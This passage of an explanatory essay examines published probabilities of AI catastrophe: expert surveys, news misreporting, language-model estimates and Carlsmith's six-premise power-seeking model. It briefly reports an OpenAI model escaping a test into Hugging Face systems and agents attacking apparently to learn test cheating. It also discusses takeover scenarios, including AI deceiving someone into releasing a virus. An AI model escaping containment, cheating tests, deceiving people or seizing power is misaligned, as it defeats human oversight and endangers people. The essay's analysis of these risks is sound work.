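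The financial threshold was originally $10 billion. Six people who tested the survey found this too low, and estimates of existing damage exceeded it, so the researchers raised it to $100 billion. They left the upper limit for severe harm at $10 billion, so a loss of $50 billion falls between two levels, and at least one expert noticed this and asked where to put it.

Some experts thought that even the higher threshold had already been passed. One wrote that $100 billion over the five years of the forecast is $20 billion a year, and that AI-assisted cyberattacks already cost far more than that. On this reading, ordinary losses can add up to a catastrophe. The FBI recorded nearly $21 billion in cybercrime losses for 2025, which would come to about $105 billion over five years without any increase, though not all of those crimes involved AI. Another expert calculated that a million software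 engineers each losing a year's salary of $100,000 would also be a catastrophe, even in a flourishing economy. A third asked whether to count all the harm AI does or only the harm that would not have happened without it. Experts who answered these questions differently were giving probabilities for different events.

Some of the other thresholds are lower than the word "catastrophic" suggests. The threshold for infrastructure is a continental to global collapse, with "multiple countries without power" as an example. In April 2025, a blackout unrelated to AI left most of Spain and Portugal without electricity for hours. That fits the example, though few people would call it a continental collapse.

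### From the survey to the headlines

Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* opened by reporting that experts see a one-in-five chance of AI acquiring dangerous abilities with weapons or doing damage that "could kill millions", but gave the full definition several paragraphs later. The headline also presents a ranking by severity as a ranking by probability. Axios then said the chances stayed above 10 percent even with mitigations, although two of its five risks, competitive dynamics and false information, fell below that.

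NDTV Profit's *AI Could Create Catastrophic Risks By 2030* shortened the definition, keeping the casualties and the $100 billion but dropping the intangible harms. The South Korean newspaper Segye Ilbo's *AI, 5년 내 수백만명 사망·수백조원 손실 초래 가능성* listed all three parts, but reported an average chance of "20 percent or more" that AI would have catastrophic results, as if the experts had estimated a single overall risk. A short article in the Australian trade publication IDM, *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*, accurately gave the whole definition in its second sentence and then explained the Delphi rounds.

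The strangest version was in International Business Times' *Scientists Were Asked About Top AI-Related Risks* (2026), with the rest of the headline reading "One In Five Think It Could Develop Dangerous Capabilities". This turns an average probability into a share of experts. An average of 20 percent could mean that every expert gave 20 percent, or that a fifth of them were certain and the rest saw no risk. The experts were also estimating the chance that such capabilities would lead to catastrophe, not the chance that AI would develop them. Coincidentally, a similar share of experts, 21.6 percent, included dangerous capabilities when the researchers asked all of them to pick the three risks that concerned them most.

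Axios connected the study to the previous week's news that an OpenAI model had broken out of a test and into the systems of the AI platform Hugging Face. The experts had given their final answers eight months earlier, so their figures can't reflect the incident.

### Combining risks that overlap

A reader who sees five risks in a list may well want to know the chance that at least one of them ends in catastrophe. For two events A and B, the rule is

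P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B)

The last term subtracts the cases in which both happen, which simple addition would count twice. The chances of catastrophe from dangerous capabilities (21.5 percent) and from weapons and cyberattacks (21 percent) add up to 42.5 percent. If the two are independent, meaning that neither makes the other more or less likely, both happen with probability 0.215 × 0.21, or 4.5 percent, and the combined chance is 38 percent. If two-thirds of the catastrophes from weapons and cyberattacks would also count as catastrophes from dangerous capabilities, the overlap is 14 percent and the combined chance is 28.5 percent.

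For all five risks, independence makes the calculation simple, because the chance of avoiding every catastrophe is the product of the chances of avoiding each one:

1 − (0.785 × 0.79 × 0.82 × 0.834 × 0.872) ≈ 0.63

The result is 63 percent. A journalist could round either this or the forecasting panel's figures to "a 65 percent chance of major global disaster". But the same five numbers are consistent with very different answers. The combined chance is only 21.5 percent if every catastrophe from the other four risks would also count as one from dangerous capabilities, and 89.9 percent, the sum of the five, if no two of the catastrophes can happen together.

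The study doesn't make any of these claims. Saeri and colleagues write that they did not assess the joint probability and that catastrophic outcomes are likely to be correlated. According to the study's press release on GlobeNewswire, the researchers warned against combining the figures because the categories overlap.

The definitions of the risks overlap. Dangerous capabilities include the ability to develop weapons and carry out cyberattacks, and Saeri and colleagues say that an AI system that helps someone make a bioweapon plausibly belongs in both categories. Two of the 24 risks, governance failure and competitive dynamics (a race between companies or countries that leads them to release unsafe systems), are causes of disasters more than kinds of disaster. If a company rushed out a model that regulators had failed to check, and a terrorist used it to create a pandemic, that pandemic could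 count under four headings.

If the risks tend to strike together, the chance of at least one catastrophe is below 63 percent, but calculating how far below requires knowing how much they overlap. The list of categories also affects the result. Eighteen independent risks of 10 percent each give an 85 percent chance of at least one catastrophe. Splitting "weapons and cyberattacks" into two risks, each with a 15 percent chance, would raise the figure further, even though the actual danger would be the same.

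A safer summary of the results appears in the University of Queensland's *Global experts assess risk of AI catastrophes* (2026), where Michael Noetel, one of the study's leaders, says the experts saw "at least a 10 per cent probability" of catastrophic outcomes unless something changes. The chance of at least one catastrophe can't be lower than the chance of any particular one, so this minimum holds however much the risks overlap. By the same reasoning, he could have said at least 21.5 percent. Strictly, even this treats the averages as one person's beliefs, although a different group of experts rated each risk.

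### Who chose to answer

The researchers invited 826 experts who were in their database or recommended by a colleague, and 163 (20 percent) completed the survey. The rest of the panel apparently came from professional networks and a public self-nomination form. The researchers looked for people with substantial knowledge or experience of the harms of AI, which excludes AI researchers who never thought the harms worth studying.

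Saeri and colleagues say that experts who volunteer for such surveys may be more worried than experts in general, and that asking them only about their own specialties may have raised the figures further. The effect could be large. If the 20 percent who answered gave an average of 21.5 percent, and the other 80 percent would have given 5 percent, the average for everyone invited would be about 8 percent. The 5 percent is invented, but nothing in the study rules it out. Also, 79 percent of the panel came from Europe or North America.

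The participants are specialists in AI risk, not forecasters with a record of accurate predictions. Specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than superforecasters do, as they did in the 2022 tournament. Saeri and colleagues wanted specialists because generalists may not know enough to tell 24 technical risks apart. This is a better reason to trust the specialists' comparison of the risks than their percentages. The researchers also report that their results match those of forecasting platforms "within an order of magnitude". This is weak support for the percentages, since an estimate of about 2 percent would be within an order of magnitude of 21.5 percent.

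The forecasting panel gave a 62 percent chance of an AI-driven event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050, which corresponds to about 16 percent by 2031. Any single event that killed a million people or cost $100 billion would meet that definition. Yet the Delphi experts gave a higher probability, 21.5 percent, to catastrophes from dangerous capabilities alone, and by an earlier date. They may have already been more worried, or they may have been thinking of intangible harms, of losses that build up over five years, or of a world without new safeguards. A separate question about the chance of a million deaths would have shown how much of the difference comes from the definition.

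## The single numbers that AI researchers give

The Delphi experts rated 24 dangers one at a time, but AI researchers more often give a single number for all of them together. The best-known collection of such numbers comes from AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, which has surveyed published AI researchers four times since 2016. In the surveys' main question, respondents estimate the probability that future AI advances will cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The question sets no deadline, and respondents decide for themselves what to assume about laws and safety measures.

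In October 2023, 1,321 researchers answered the question in this form. Their median answer was 5 percent and their mean 16.2 percent, according to *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026). AI Impacts repeated the survey in December 2024 but did not publish the results until September 2026, as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The median rose to 10 percent and the mean to 18.3 percent, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026).

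### From 5 percent to 10

The median doubled in 14 months, but the means suggest that researchers' worry grew much less. Most people give round numbers when they estimate a probability like this, so the median tends to stay the same for years and then jump. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) describes the first survey, which used a slightly different question, about the long-run effects of machines that outperform humans. The median chance given for an "extremely bad" outcome, such as extinction, was 5 percent. AI Impacts lists eight medians for questions of this kind from 2016 to 2023, and every one is either 5 or 10 percent.

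The 2024 median only just reached 10 percent. Across all versions of the question, 51 percent of the 1,489 people who answered gave at least 10 percent. If about 15 of those who did had answered 5 percent instead, the median would have been below 10 percent, and there would have been no headline about it doubling.

The mean is so much higher than the median because answers can't go below zero. With a median of 5 percent, an answer can be at most 5 points below the median but up to 95 points above it. In 2023 the lower half of the answers, all 5 percent or less, contributed at most 2.5 points to the mean of 16.2. The upper half contributed the other 13.7 or more, so it averaged at least 27 percent. The top twentieth, who answered 70 percent or higher, contributed at least 3.5 points. A journalist could truthfully write that the typical researcher puts the risk at 5 percent, or that the more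 worried half puts it at 27 percent or more on average.

### Who answered

For its 2023 survey, AI Impacts contacted around 20,000 people who had published at five leading AI conferences or in one journal, and 15 percent responded. In 2024 it invited 19,874 people and about 10 percent replied, leaving 1,580 responses after it removed people it had invited by mistake. Researchers who fear AI might be more willing than others to answer a survey about its future, which would raise the estimates of risk.

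AI Impacts' *FAQ* gives several reasons to doubt that the 2023 results were skewed much by worried people being more likely to respond. The invitation mentioned the future of AI progress but not risk. AI Impacts also paid respondents, typically $50, which gave people a reason to take part other than fear of AI. About 95 percent of those who answered any question reached the end, so hardly anyone quit over the questions about extinction. The best evidence is that people who said they had thought little or very little about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines gave a median of 5 percent, the same as the whole group.

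That comparison makes it very unlikely that the 5 percent came from a group of especially worried researchers. It can't show what the 85 percent who didn't respond think. A researcher who thinks speculating about the future is a waste of time might ignore the invitation and might also, if pressed, put the risk near zero. Some biases run the other way. AI Impacts found that people with undergraduate degrees from Asia were less likely to respond and gave higher risks. Portfolio notes that the 2024 sample probably has too few researchers from the leading AI companies, which now publish less at these conferences.

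In 2024, about 760 researchers, 51 percent of those who answered, gave at least 10 percent. They were only 4 percent of everyone AI Impacts invited, but whatever the people who didn't reply think, 760 is enough to refute the claim that nobody who works in AI takes the danger seriously. AI Impacts considers this a good reason to collect such guesses, even though it doesn't regard them as reliable forecasts.

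### Changing the question

AI Impacts gives different versions of its question to randomly chosen respondents to see whether the wording matters. In 2023 about half saw the general version. A quarter saw one that added "within the next 100 years", and another quarter saw one about extinction or disempowerment because humans can't control advanced AI. Both additions narrow the event, so neither should raise the probability. The median was 5 percent for both the general and hundred-year versions, but 10 percent for the loss-of-control version.

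Different people answered each version, so nobody contradicted themselves. But random assignment should make the groups alike, so the higher median probably comes from the wording, though rounding may have exaggerated the difference. Naming a cause can make an outcome easier to imagine. In 1983 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman reported that people gave a higher probability to a deadly flood caused by an earthquake in California than to a deadly flood anywhere in North America.

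Forecasts of dates vary even more. In 2024 the researchers gave a 50 percent chance that by 2042 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than humans. When AI Impacts asked when every occupation could be automated, the date was 2098. Occupations consist of tasks, so the two dates should be close together. Portfolio reports that AI Impacts isn't sure why they are 56 years apart.

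The form of the answer may matter most of all. AI Impacts discusses an experiment from the report on the 2022 forecasting tournament, in which some respondents saw examples of unlikely events, such as the 1 in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then answered in the form "1 in X". Their probabilities of extinction were almost a million times lower than those of the other respondents. A reduction that large would turn 5 percent into 1 in 20 million. AI Impacts replies that someone who believes the risk is that small would naturally enter 0 or 1 percent, and that researchers who have thought a lot about the subject give answers at least as high as the rest. These are good reasons to believe that a researcher who writes 5 percent means something like 5 percent, but they don't establish that the researcher would still give that answer after spending time comparing the risk from AI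 with the risks of other unlikely events.

The event being forecast is also unclear. AI Impacts included disempowerment because it wanted to cover every outcome that would amount to the end of humanity, even if some people survived. It acknowledges that nobody can tell how much of the probability is for literal extinction, and that some evidence suggests the share is low. Headlines about a 5 or 10 percent risk of "extinction" therefore overstate the result. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports the complaint that the survey's framing encourages alarm.

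The respondents didn't seem alarmed in their other answers in 2024. Eighty-three percent were substantially or extremely concerned about AI spreading false information, compared with 46 percent for powerful AI with badly chosen goals. Asked which pace of development would make them most optimistic about the next five years, 34 percent chose a faster one and 34 percent a slower one. That is surprising, since half of them put the risk of extinction or something similar at 10 percent or more. Some may believe that the pace doesn't affect the risk, or that the benefits are worth it. Others may not be confident enough in their estimates to act on them.

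Asking researchers for words instead of a number avoids false precision, but the answers are no easier to use. Cybernews surveyed 103 AI researchers in October 2026. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 30.4 percent of them found it very plausible that self-improving AI would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, and another 33.3 percent found it somewhat plausible. Researchers may mean different probabilities by "very plausible", perhaps as low as 20 percent. A "major risk" can also exist without anything bad happening, so no later event could settle who was right.

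### The same question for 241 language models

On November 6, 2026, Kauk put the general version of the question, word for word, to language models from 33 developers. He asked each model five times without web access, averaged its answers and got usable data on 241 models. The median was 10 percent. Nine-tenths of the models had average answers between 3.5 and 15.8 percent, while nine-tenths of the AI researchers in 2023 answered between 0 and 70 percent.

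Agreement this close would be more impressive among 241 people who had thought about the question separately than it is among these models, which, like the four on the AIRO dashboard, share much of their training text. That text may well include the published survey results, and 18 percent of the explanations referred to surveys, experts, forecasters or the like. Kauk concludes that the models are unlikely to have made independent judgments and plausibly reflect an average of what humans have written, modified by the training that shapes how they respond. An AI model's estimate of a 10 percent chance of doom may therefore just repeat the result of the researchers' survey.

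Some of the variation is harder to explain as models repeating published estimates. The typical estimate rose from 7 percent among the cheapest models to 13.2 percent among the most expensive, which tend to be more capable. The higher estimates might reflect a more accurate picture of what AI can do, or a stronger influence from writing by people who worry about it. Kauk suggests withholding published estimates from a model's training data to see whether its answer changes. Longer reasoning barely changed the estimates but widened the models' stated uncertainty ranges, mostly at the upper end.

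### The same question for a Harvard audience

On March 11, 2026, about 180 people attended a public talk at Harvard by Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the answers of 89 people who completed a survey both before and after the talk. The median answer rose from the 40–60 percent range to the 60–80 percent range.

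The audience's median was about ten times the researchers' 2023 median before Soares spoke. People who spend an evening on a book with that title are likely to be worried already. The organizers also changed the question by telling respondents to assume that AI companies would proceed "largely unimpeded by external intervention", which rules out government intervention. Respondents chose one of seven ranges instead of writing a number. The middle range was 40 to 60 percent, labeled "roughly a coin flip", and only one range covered everything below 5 percent. People who are unsure often pick the middle of a scale, and many say "fifty-fifty" to mean they have no idea.

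Kestin and Soares acknowledge these differences, but because they were all present at once, no one can tell how much each contributed. The organizers could have measured the effect of the new condition by including it for a random half of the audience.

The change during the event is better evidence, because the same people answered the same question an hour apart. Twenty-nine raised their estimate and six lowered it. Nine of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject raised their estimate and none lowered it, while two of the ten who called themselves experts lowered theirs and none raised it. So an hour of argument can change a newcomer's estimate by about 20 points, although some may have felt that they ought to agree with the speaker. Kestin raised counterarguments in a conversation that took up most of the hour, but a talk by a skeptic might have lowered the same newcomers'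 estimates. Soares was the speaker and also co-wrote the study, and nobody has repeated it with a different speaker.

### The numbers of September 2026

Surveys at least ask everyone the same question, whereas individuals who volunteer a number choose which event it refers to and often leave out the other details. The public argument about such numbers intensified on September 8, 2026, when the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. In a post reproduced in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), he wrote that the people building AI believe "it could kill us all by the end of the decade", but he gave no probability. Hubinger, his colleague at Anthropic, then put the chance of human extinction within the next decade at more than 10 percent.

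Hubinger's statement is one of the more precise ones, but others soon changed it as they repeated it. A summary at the top of the Los Angeles Times article replaced "within the next decade" with "this decade". That brings the deadline forward to the end of 2030, which more than doubles the annual risk implied by his 10 percent.

The next number came from Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks. According to IBTimes' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*, he told the BBC that a 10 percent chance of AI killing everyone within a decade "doesn't seem an unreasonable estimate", and added that nobody knows how to estimate it. NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* turned this into a claim by Hinton "that there is a 10 per cent chance". Hubinger had published the same figure and time window that week. Hinton was probably endorsing a number already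 in the news, so the two statements shouldn't count as independent estimates.

Palisade Research, a nonprofit, then released interviews with 12 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the chance of human extinction at at least 10 percent, which he called absurdly high. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at both OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put it at roughly 50 percent. Palisade found its interviewees through its own contacts and acknowledges that the sample isn't representative and has too many members of safety teams.

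Irving has explained his 50 percent as the middle of a range from 10 to 90. Nothing anyone could learn before tossing a fair coin would change its 50 percent probability, but a person with Irving's range could move to 20 or 80 percent after one persuasive discovery. The two probabilities are equivalent for a bet made today, but the difference matters a lot when deciding whether to fund research before acting, since research can't improve a guess about a coin.

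*Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) notes that Irving gave no time horizon. It also cites a report that Marcus Williams of OpenAI put the risk at 70 percent within three years without regulation or a coordinated slowdown. Paul Christiano, who helped develop the training of language models on human feedback, gave no percentage. He sees a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control in the very near term, according to *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026). A year earlier, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said at an Axios event that there was a 25 percent chance of things going really badly.

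Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, told the Wall Street Journal in 2024 that talk of AI threatening humanity was "complete B.S." He argues that language models lack the memory, planning and understanding of the physical world that a cat has, and that intelligence doesn't bring a desire to dominate. About 700 AI agents took part in the Hugging Face attack in July 2026 without needing that understanding, which counts against his first argument. But the investigators found no attempt to dominate anyone, which is consistent with his second, and the main purpose was apparently to learn how to cheat on a test.

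The table sets these statements side by side. A blank means that the reported statement gave nothing under that heading.

| Speaker | Figure | Event | Time window | Condition | Stated method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hubinger | More than 10% | Human extinction | Next decade | | |
| Hinton | 10% is "not unreasonable" | AI kills all humans | A decade | | Says nobody knows how to estimate it |
| Nanda | At least 10% | Human extinction | | | |
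| Amodei | 25% | Things go really badly | | | |
| Irving | About 50% | Human extinction | | | Middle of a range from 10 to 90% |
| Williams | 70% | Human extinction | Three years | No regulation or coordinated slowdown | |
| Yudkowsky and Soares | No percentage | Everyone dies | | Companies build superhuman AI with present methods | Argument in their book |
| Christiano | "Meaningful risk" | Irreversible loss of control | Very near term | | |
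| LeCun | No percentage | | | | Argument from the limits of current AI |

Only four of the nine rows give a method, and none of those methods derives a percentage from evidence. In Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, objected that scientific claims must be possible to prove or disprove. Hubinger's forecast has a clear event and deadline, but if humanity survived to 2036, that would do little to disprove a figure just above 10 percent.

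### If nothing is done, or all things considered

The expression P(doom), which uses the mathematical notation for a probability, started half as a joke among people who discussed AI risk online, and it spread in 2023 after OpenAI released GPT-4. People disagree about what counts as doom, and they use the expression for two different probabilities. One is the chance of disaster if nobody does anything more to prevent it. The other is the overall chance, which takes into account that governments or companies might act in time.

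The two can be far apart even for one person. Suppose someone agrees with Williams that the risk without regulation or a slowdown is 70 percent. If they also think there is an 85 percent chance of one or the other, and that either would remove the danger, their overall estimate of the risk is 0.15 × 70, or 10.5 percent. They could honestly give either number as their P(doom), and a reader who saw both would think two people disagreed. Soares comes close to giving both. The book's title is a conditional statement about what happens if anyone builds superhuman AI. In his interview with Scripps News, he called human extinction "the most likely outcome", which allows for the possibility that nobody builds it.

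Those who favor the first meaning argue that a warning should describe the danger that people can still avert. An overall forecast could be low because the forecaster expects a strong response, and readers might then decide that none is needed. A commenter on Hanania's article writes that some unknown share of the optimistic forecasts must already assume that governments will ban or seriously restrict the technology.

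The case for the second meaning, the overall forecast, is that "nothing is done" has never been a real possibility. AI companies already employ safety teams, and governments have begun to pass laws. Anyone who estimates the risk without these efforts must decide which ones to exclude, and two people who exclude different ones are estimating different events. Only the overall forecast can be scored against what happens. People also need it to plan their own lives, since what happens to them depends on how the world turns out. Neither number shows how much a particular policy would lower the risk.

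Taken literally, the AI Impacts question is about the overall probability, but a researcher could answer it while picturing a world without new safeguards. Some of the spread in the answers may come from this. Whatever its other faults, the Harvard version removes most of the ambiguity.

A third source of confusion is that a number may be the speaker's own opinion or a compromise with other people's. In 2024 Hinton said that his own estimate was above 50 percent, but that he usually quoted 10 to 20 percent because many people he respected thought the risk was lower. Considering other informed people's views is sensible, but if everyone adjusts their number this way before publishing it, agreement among the numbers is no longer independent evidence.

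### What building AI teaches

People who build AI know things that outsiders don't, because they use models before the public does, see how often those models misbehave in tests, and have tried to correct the misbehavior. This helps with two parts of the forecast: how fast AI will improve and whether its developers can control it. They may also know what their colleagues really think. Coxon says that executives tone down their public remarks and that he hears the same people express fear in private.

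Insiders are also a self-selected group. People who expect powerful AI soon are more likely to join a company that is trying to build it, and people who think it is dangerous are more likely to join the safety team. Their employers gain something from talk of AI's enormous power and lose something from talk of its enormous danger, so it is hard to tell which way loyalty would bias them. Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind recommends being suspicious of her own views because an AI company pays her.

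Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Twenty of them named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks. But university researchers were more skeptical than researchers at the leading companies of the idea that AI would set off explosive growth by improving itself. The company researchers may have had better evidence, or the companies may have hired people who already believed it. We can't tell from interviews which explanation is right, though the companies could help by publishing more of what they measure.

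Working on AI doesn't give anyone practice at forecasting its final effects. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) points out that experts can't have a track record of predicting when AI will match human abilities in general. The same is true of predicting extinction. The closest evidence comes from the 2022 tournament, where the experts underestimated AI progress less than the superforecasters did, but the two groups were about equally accurate overall. Knowing the field seems to help a little in predicting what AI will be able to do, but nobody has yet shown that it helps in predicting how many people AI will kill.

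The rest of the forecast depends on subjects other than machine learning. In a common extinction scenario, an AI system designs a virus and tricks someone into releasing it. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project told Scripps News that he finds this easy to imagine, since people already ask AI which laboratory experiments to run and a much cleverer system could deceive them. In the same article, Eric Xing, who holds doctorates in microbiology and computer science, said that an attempt to make such a virus would most likely fail, because each piece has to come together in the right order and under the right conditions. Expertise in machine learning can't settle whether the virus would work, and it is little help in predicting how governments would respond to a first attack.

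These estimates are therefore most useful as evidence that people who know the technology well can't rule out a disaster. They are poor evidence that the probability is 10 percent rather than 3 or 30, which is part of why Narayanan and Kapoor object to using such figures in policy. Hubinger's number would be more useful if he had published the sequence of events behind it, with a probability for each step. Xing could then dispute the step about the virus and leave the steps about AI to people who build it.

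## Multiplying the steps that would lead to catastrophe

Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) divides one path to disaster into six premises, gives each a probability and multiplies them. He wrote it for Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds research on AI safety. He estimated the probability of disaster by this path at about 5 percent by 2070, and in May 2022 he raised the estimate to more than 10 percent.

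He defines an existential catastrophe as an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures open to human civilization. On this path, AI systems take power that nobody meant to give them, and humans never get it back. People might survive that, so the 5 percent is not a forecast of extinction, or of the 800 million deaths that LEAP's experts considered.

### Six premises and their product

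Each probability assumes that all the earlier premises are true. That is why Carlsmith can multiply them, since for any three events

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B if A) × P(C if A and B)

and the rule extends to six. The premises concern AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science, hacking or persuasion. These systems also make and carry out plans, and understand what they could gain from power over people. The last two columns show the final result if that one probability is ten points lower or higher.

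| Premise, by 2070 | Probability if the earlier premises are true | Product so far | Result if 10 points lower | Result if 10 points higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Such systems are possible and affordable to build | 65% | 65% | 4.3% | 5.9% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% | 4.5% | 5.8% |
| Safe ones are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive to use | 40% | 20.8% | 3.9% | 6.4% |
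| Some systems in use seek power and do more than $1 trillion in damage | 65% | 13.5% | 4.3% | 5.9% |
| Nearly all of humanity permanently loses power to them | 40% | 5.4% | 3.9% | 6.4% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% | 4.6% | 5.4% (at 100%) |

Carlsmith bases the 65 percent for feasibility on his colleagues' research on AI progress and on expert opinion, and he invites readers to replace it with their own figure. He goes no higher than 80 percent for incentives because collections of specialized tools might do the work as well as systems that plan. He gives the next premise only 40 percent, partly because he expects testing to reveal many dangerous tendencies before release and expects companies to fear lawsuits and regulation.

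If safe systems do turn out to be much harder to build, he puts the probability of a trillion dollars in damage at 65 percent, because he expects the least responsible developers to use unsafe ones and others to feel pressure to follow. If that damage occurs, he puts the probability that humans lose power at only 40 percent, because a trillion dollars is the damage of about six Hurricane Katrinas and people could still regain control afterward. He leaves a 5 percent chance that losing power would not be a catastrophe, since the AI systems might create a good future themselves, a question he says he hasn't thought about very much.

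Two of these probabilities are 65 percent. The first is the chance that people will be able to build a technology, which would do no harm by itself. The second is the chance of a disaster if three assumptions are true, and Carlsmith thinks there is only a 21 percent chance that all three are. His overall probability for a trillion dollars in damage by this path is 13.5 percent, so quoting the second 65 percent without its assumptions makes the damage look almost five times as likely as he thinks it is.

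### Ten points up or down

Changing the probability of any one premise by ten points keeps the result between 3.9 and 6.4 percent. Changes to the two premises at 40 percent matter most, because ten points is a quarter of 40 but only about a tenth of 95. A skeptic could therefore lower the estimate more by disputing how hard it is to build safe systems, or whether people could regain control, than by disputing the last premise.

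Changing all six probabilities together has a much larger effect. If each is ten points lower, the result is 1.6 percent. If each is ten points higher, with the last capped at 100 percent, the result is 12.7 percent. Two people who differ by no more than 20 points on any question could therefore reach risk estimates that differ by a factor of nearly eight.

Carlsmith got an even wider range, from about 1 to about 40 percent, when he used the lowest and highest values he found plausible. He says his central estimate moves between 1 and 10 percent with his mood and with whichever arguments he has in mind. His later increase to more than 10 percent is within the wider range. His note doesn't give the premises he changed, but doubling either of the two 40 percent estimates would be enough to produce the new total. Someone who is certain that such systems will be feasible by 2070 can replace the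 first 65 percent with 100, which gives a total of 7.9 percent.

### Whether long chains make a risk look too small

One objection to this method is that dividing a disaster into many steps lowers its estimated probability whether or not the disaster is unlikely. Yudkowsky calls this the multiple stage fallacy. People hesitate to give any step a very high probability, so each added step lowers the estimate. Ten steps at 80 percent each give a total probability of 11 percent, so a forecaster could make almost any event look improbable by dividing it into enough steps.

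People may also fail to imagine fully that the earlier steps have come true. If AI systems have already done a trillion dollars in damage despite years of smaller accidents, governments must have responded badly, and that should raise the chance that they will respond badly again. Consider a world that is equally likely to be careless, in which case each step towards disaster has a 90 percent chance, or careful, in which case each has a 10 percent chance. Before anything happens, every step has a 50 percent chance. Multiplying 50 by 50 gives 25 percent for two steps, but the right answer is

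0.5 × 0.9² + 0.5 × 0.1² = 0.41

or 41 percent. The first step makes it likely that the world is careless, which raises the chance of the second from 50 to 82 percent. For six steps, multiplying the 50s gives less than 2 percent, while the right answer is about 27 percent.

Carlsmith knew of this objection and repeated his calculation with three premises instead of six. He gave them probabilities of 65, 35 and 20 percent, which again multiply to about 5 percent. He doubts that this helps much, since he was already used to thinking in six steps and had tried to keep his answers consistent.

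Alex Bates, a health economist, ran a better test by asking people to estimate both the steps and the total. His paper *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* reports the answers of 42 people from online communities that discuss the dangers of AI. They estimated the chance that out-of-control AI would cause an existential catastrophe if someone invents artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human abilities. Multiplying their average answers for six steps gave 18.7 percent, but their direct estimates of the total averaged 23.2 percent. For the 14 who considered themselves at least marginally expert, the figures were 29.6 and 39.1 percent. Multiplying the steps gave lower results, as the objection predicts, but only by a fifth to a quarter. The true effect may be larger, because the same people gave both answers and could have adjusted one to fit the other.

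Carlsmith points out that estimating the total directly can hide how many separate things have to happen. In the discussion of his *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, he rejected the idea of giving up on dividing claims into parts. Some events do require many steps. Even the best player has a small chance of winning a knockout tournament, and it is not a fallacy to calculate that chance by multiplying the chances of winning each match.

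A commenter on the draft report objected that a 5 percent risk means 95 percent confidence that no such disaster will happen by 2070, which seemed to them far too confident. Carlsmith has the opposite doubt, because his scenario feels to him like "a very specific way things could go", and he thinks such visions of the future generally turn out wrong. The two disagree about what to expect without a strong argument. Being 95 percent confident of safety needs a lot of support if disaster is the normal result of building machines more capable than people, but it is modest if the disaster is one elaborate story among thousands. The arithmetic is the same in both cases, so it can't show which starting point is right.

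### Several routes to one disaster

Multiplying the steps gives the probability of only one path to a disaster, and there may be others. Carlsmith calls his figure a lower bound even for catastrophes from power-seeking AI before 2070. For example, someone might build a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity even without a strong incentive, or a system too simple to meet his definition might seek power. He would add a percentage point or two for such cases. He leaves out the danger that people might use AI to take power for themselves.

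Critch and Tsimerman (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, sort the ways AI could lead to the deaths of all or almost all humans by who intends to kill: states, other institutions, individuals, the AI itself, or nobody. They observe that humanity has to prevent all five to survive. If the five were independent and each had a 5 percent chance of happening, the chance of at least one happening would be 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23 percent.

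Critch and Tsimerman call their observation a tautology, and it is true however unlikely each route is. The 5 percent figures are only an illustration. A forecaster would have to estimate the probability of every route and, as with the risks in the Delphi study, judge how much the routes overlap. Listing routes also has the opposite bias to listing steps, because someone who hesitates to give any route less than 1 percent can raise the total by thinking of more routes.

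*Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* makes a related complaint that Carlsmith's framing may lead readers to underestimate the risk, because it asks whether humanity can avoid a catastrophe rather than whether it can reach a state in which one is extremely unlikely. Soares had raised a similar concern. The choice of framing can greatly change the estimate. A person who answers "50 percent" to every question gets a risk below 2 percent if disaster requires six things to go wrong, but above 98 percent if safety requires six things to go right.

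One can tell which description fits by asking what happens if a single item changes. If nobody can ever build the systems Carlsmith describes, his disaster can't happen, so feasibility is a necessary step. But if one company makes its own system safe, another company's system may still be dangerous, so each developer is a separate route. Carlsmith's chain includes these routes within a step, because the fourth premise requires only that some systems do the damage. Twenty developers who each had an independent 5 percent chance of releasing such a system would together have a 64 percent chance, close to his estimate of 65 percent. Anyone who estimates that step by considering only one careful company will get a probability that is far too low.

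### Counting the ways to survive

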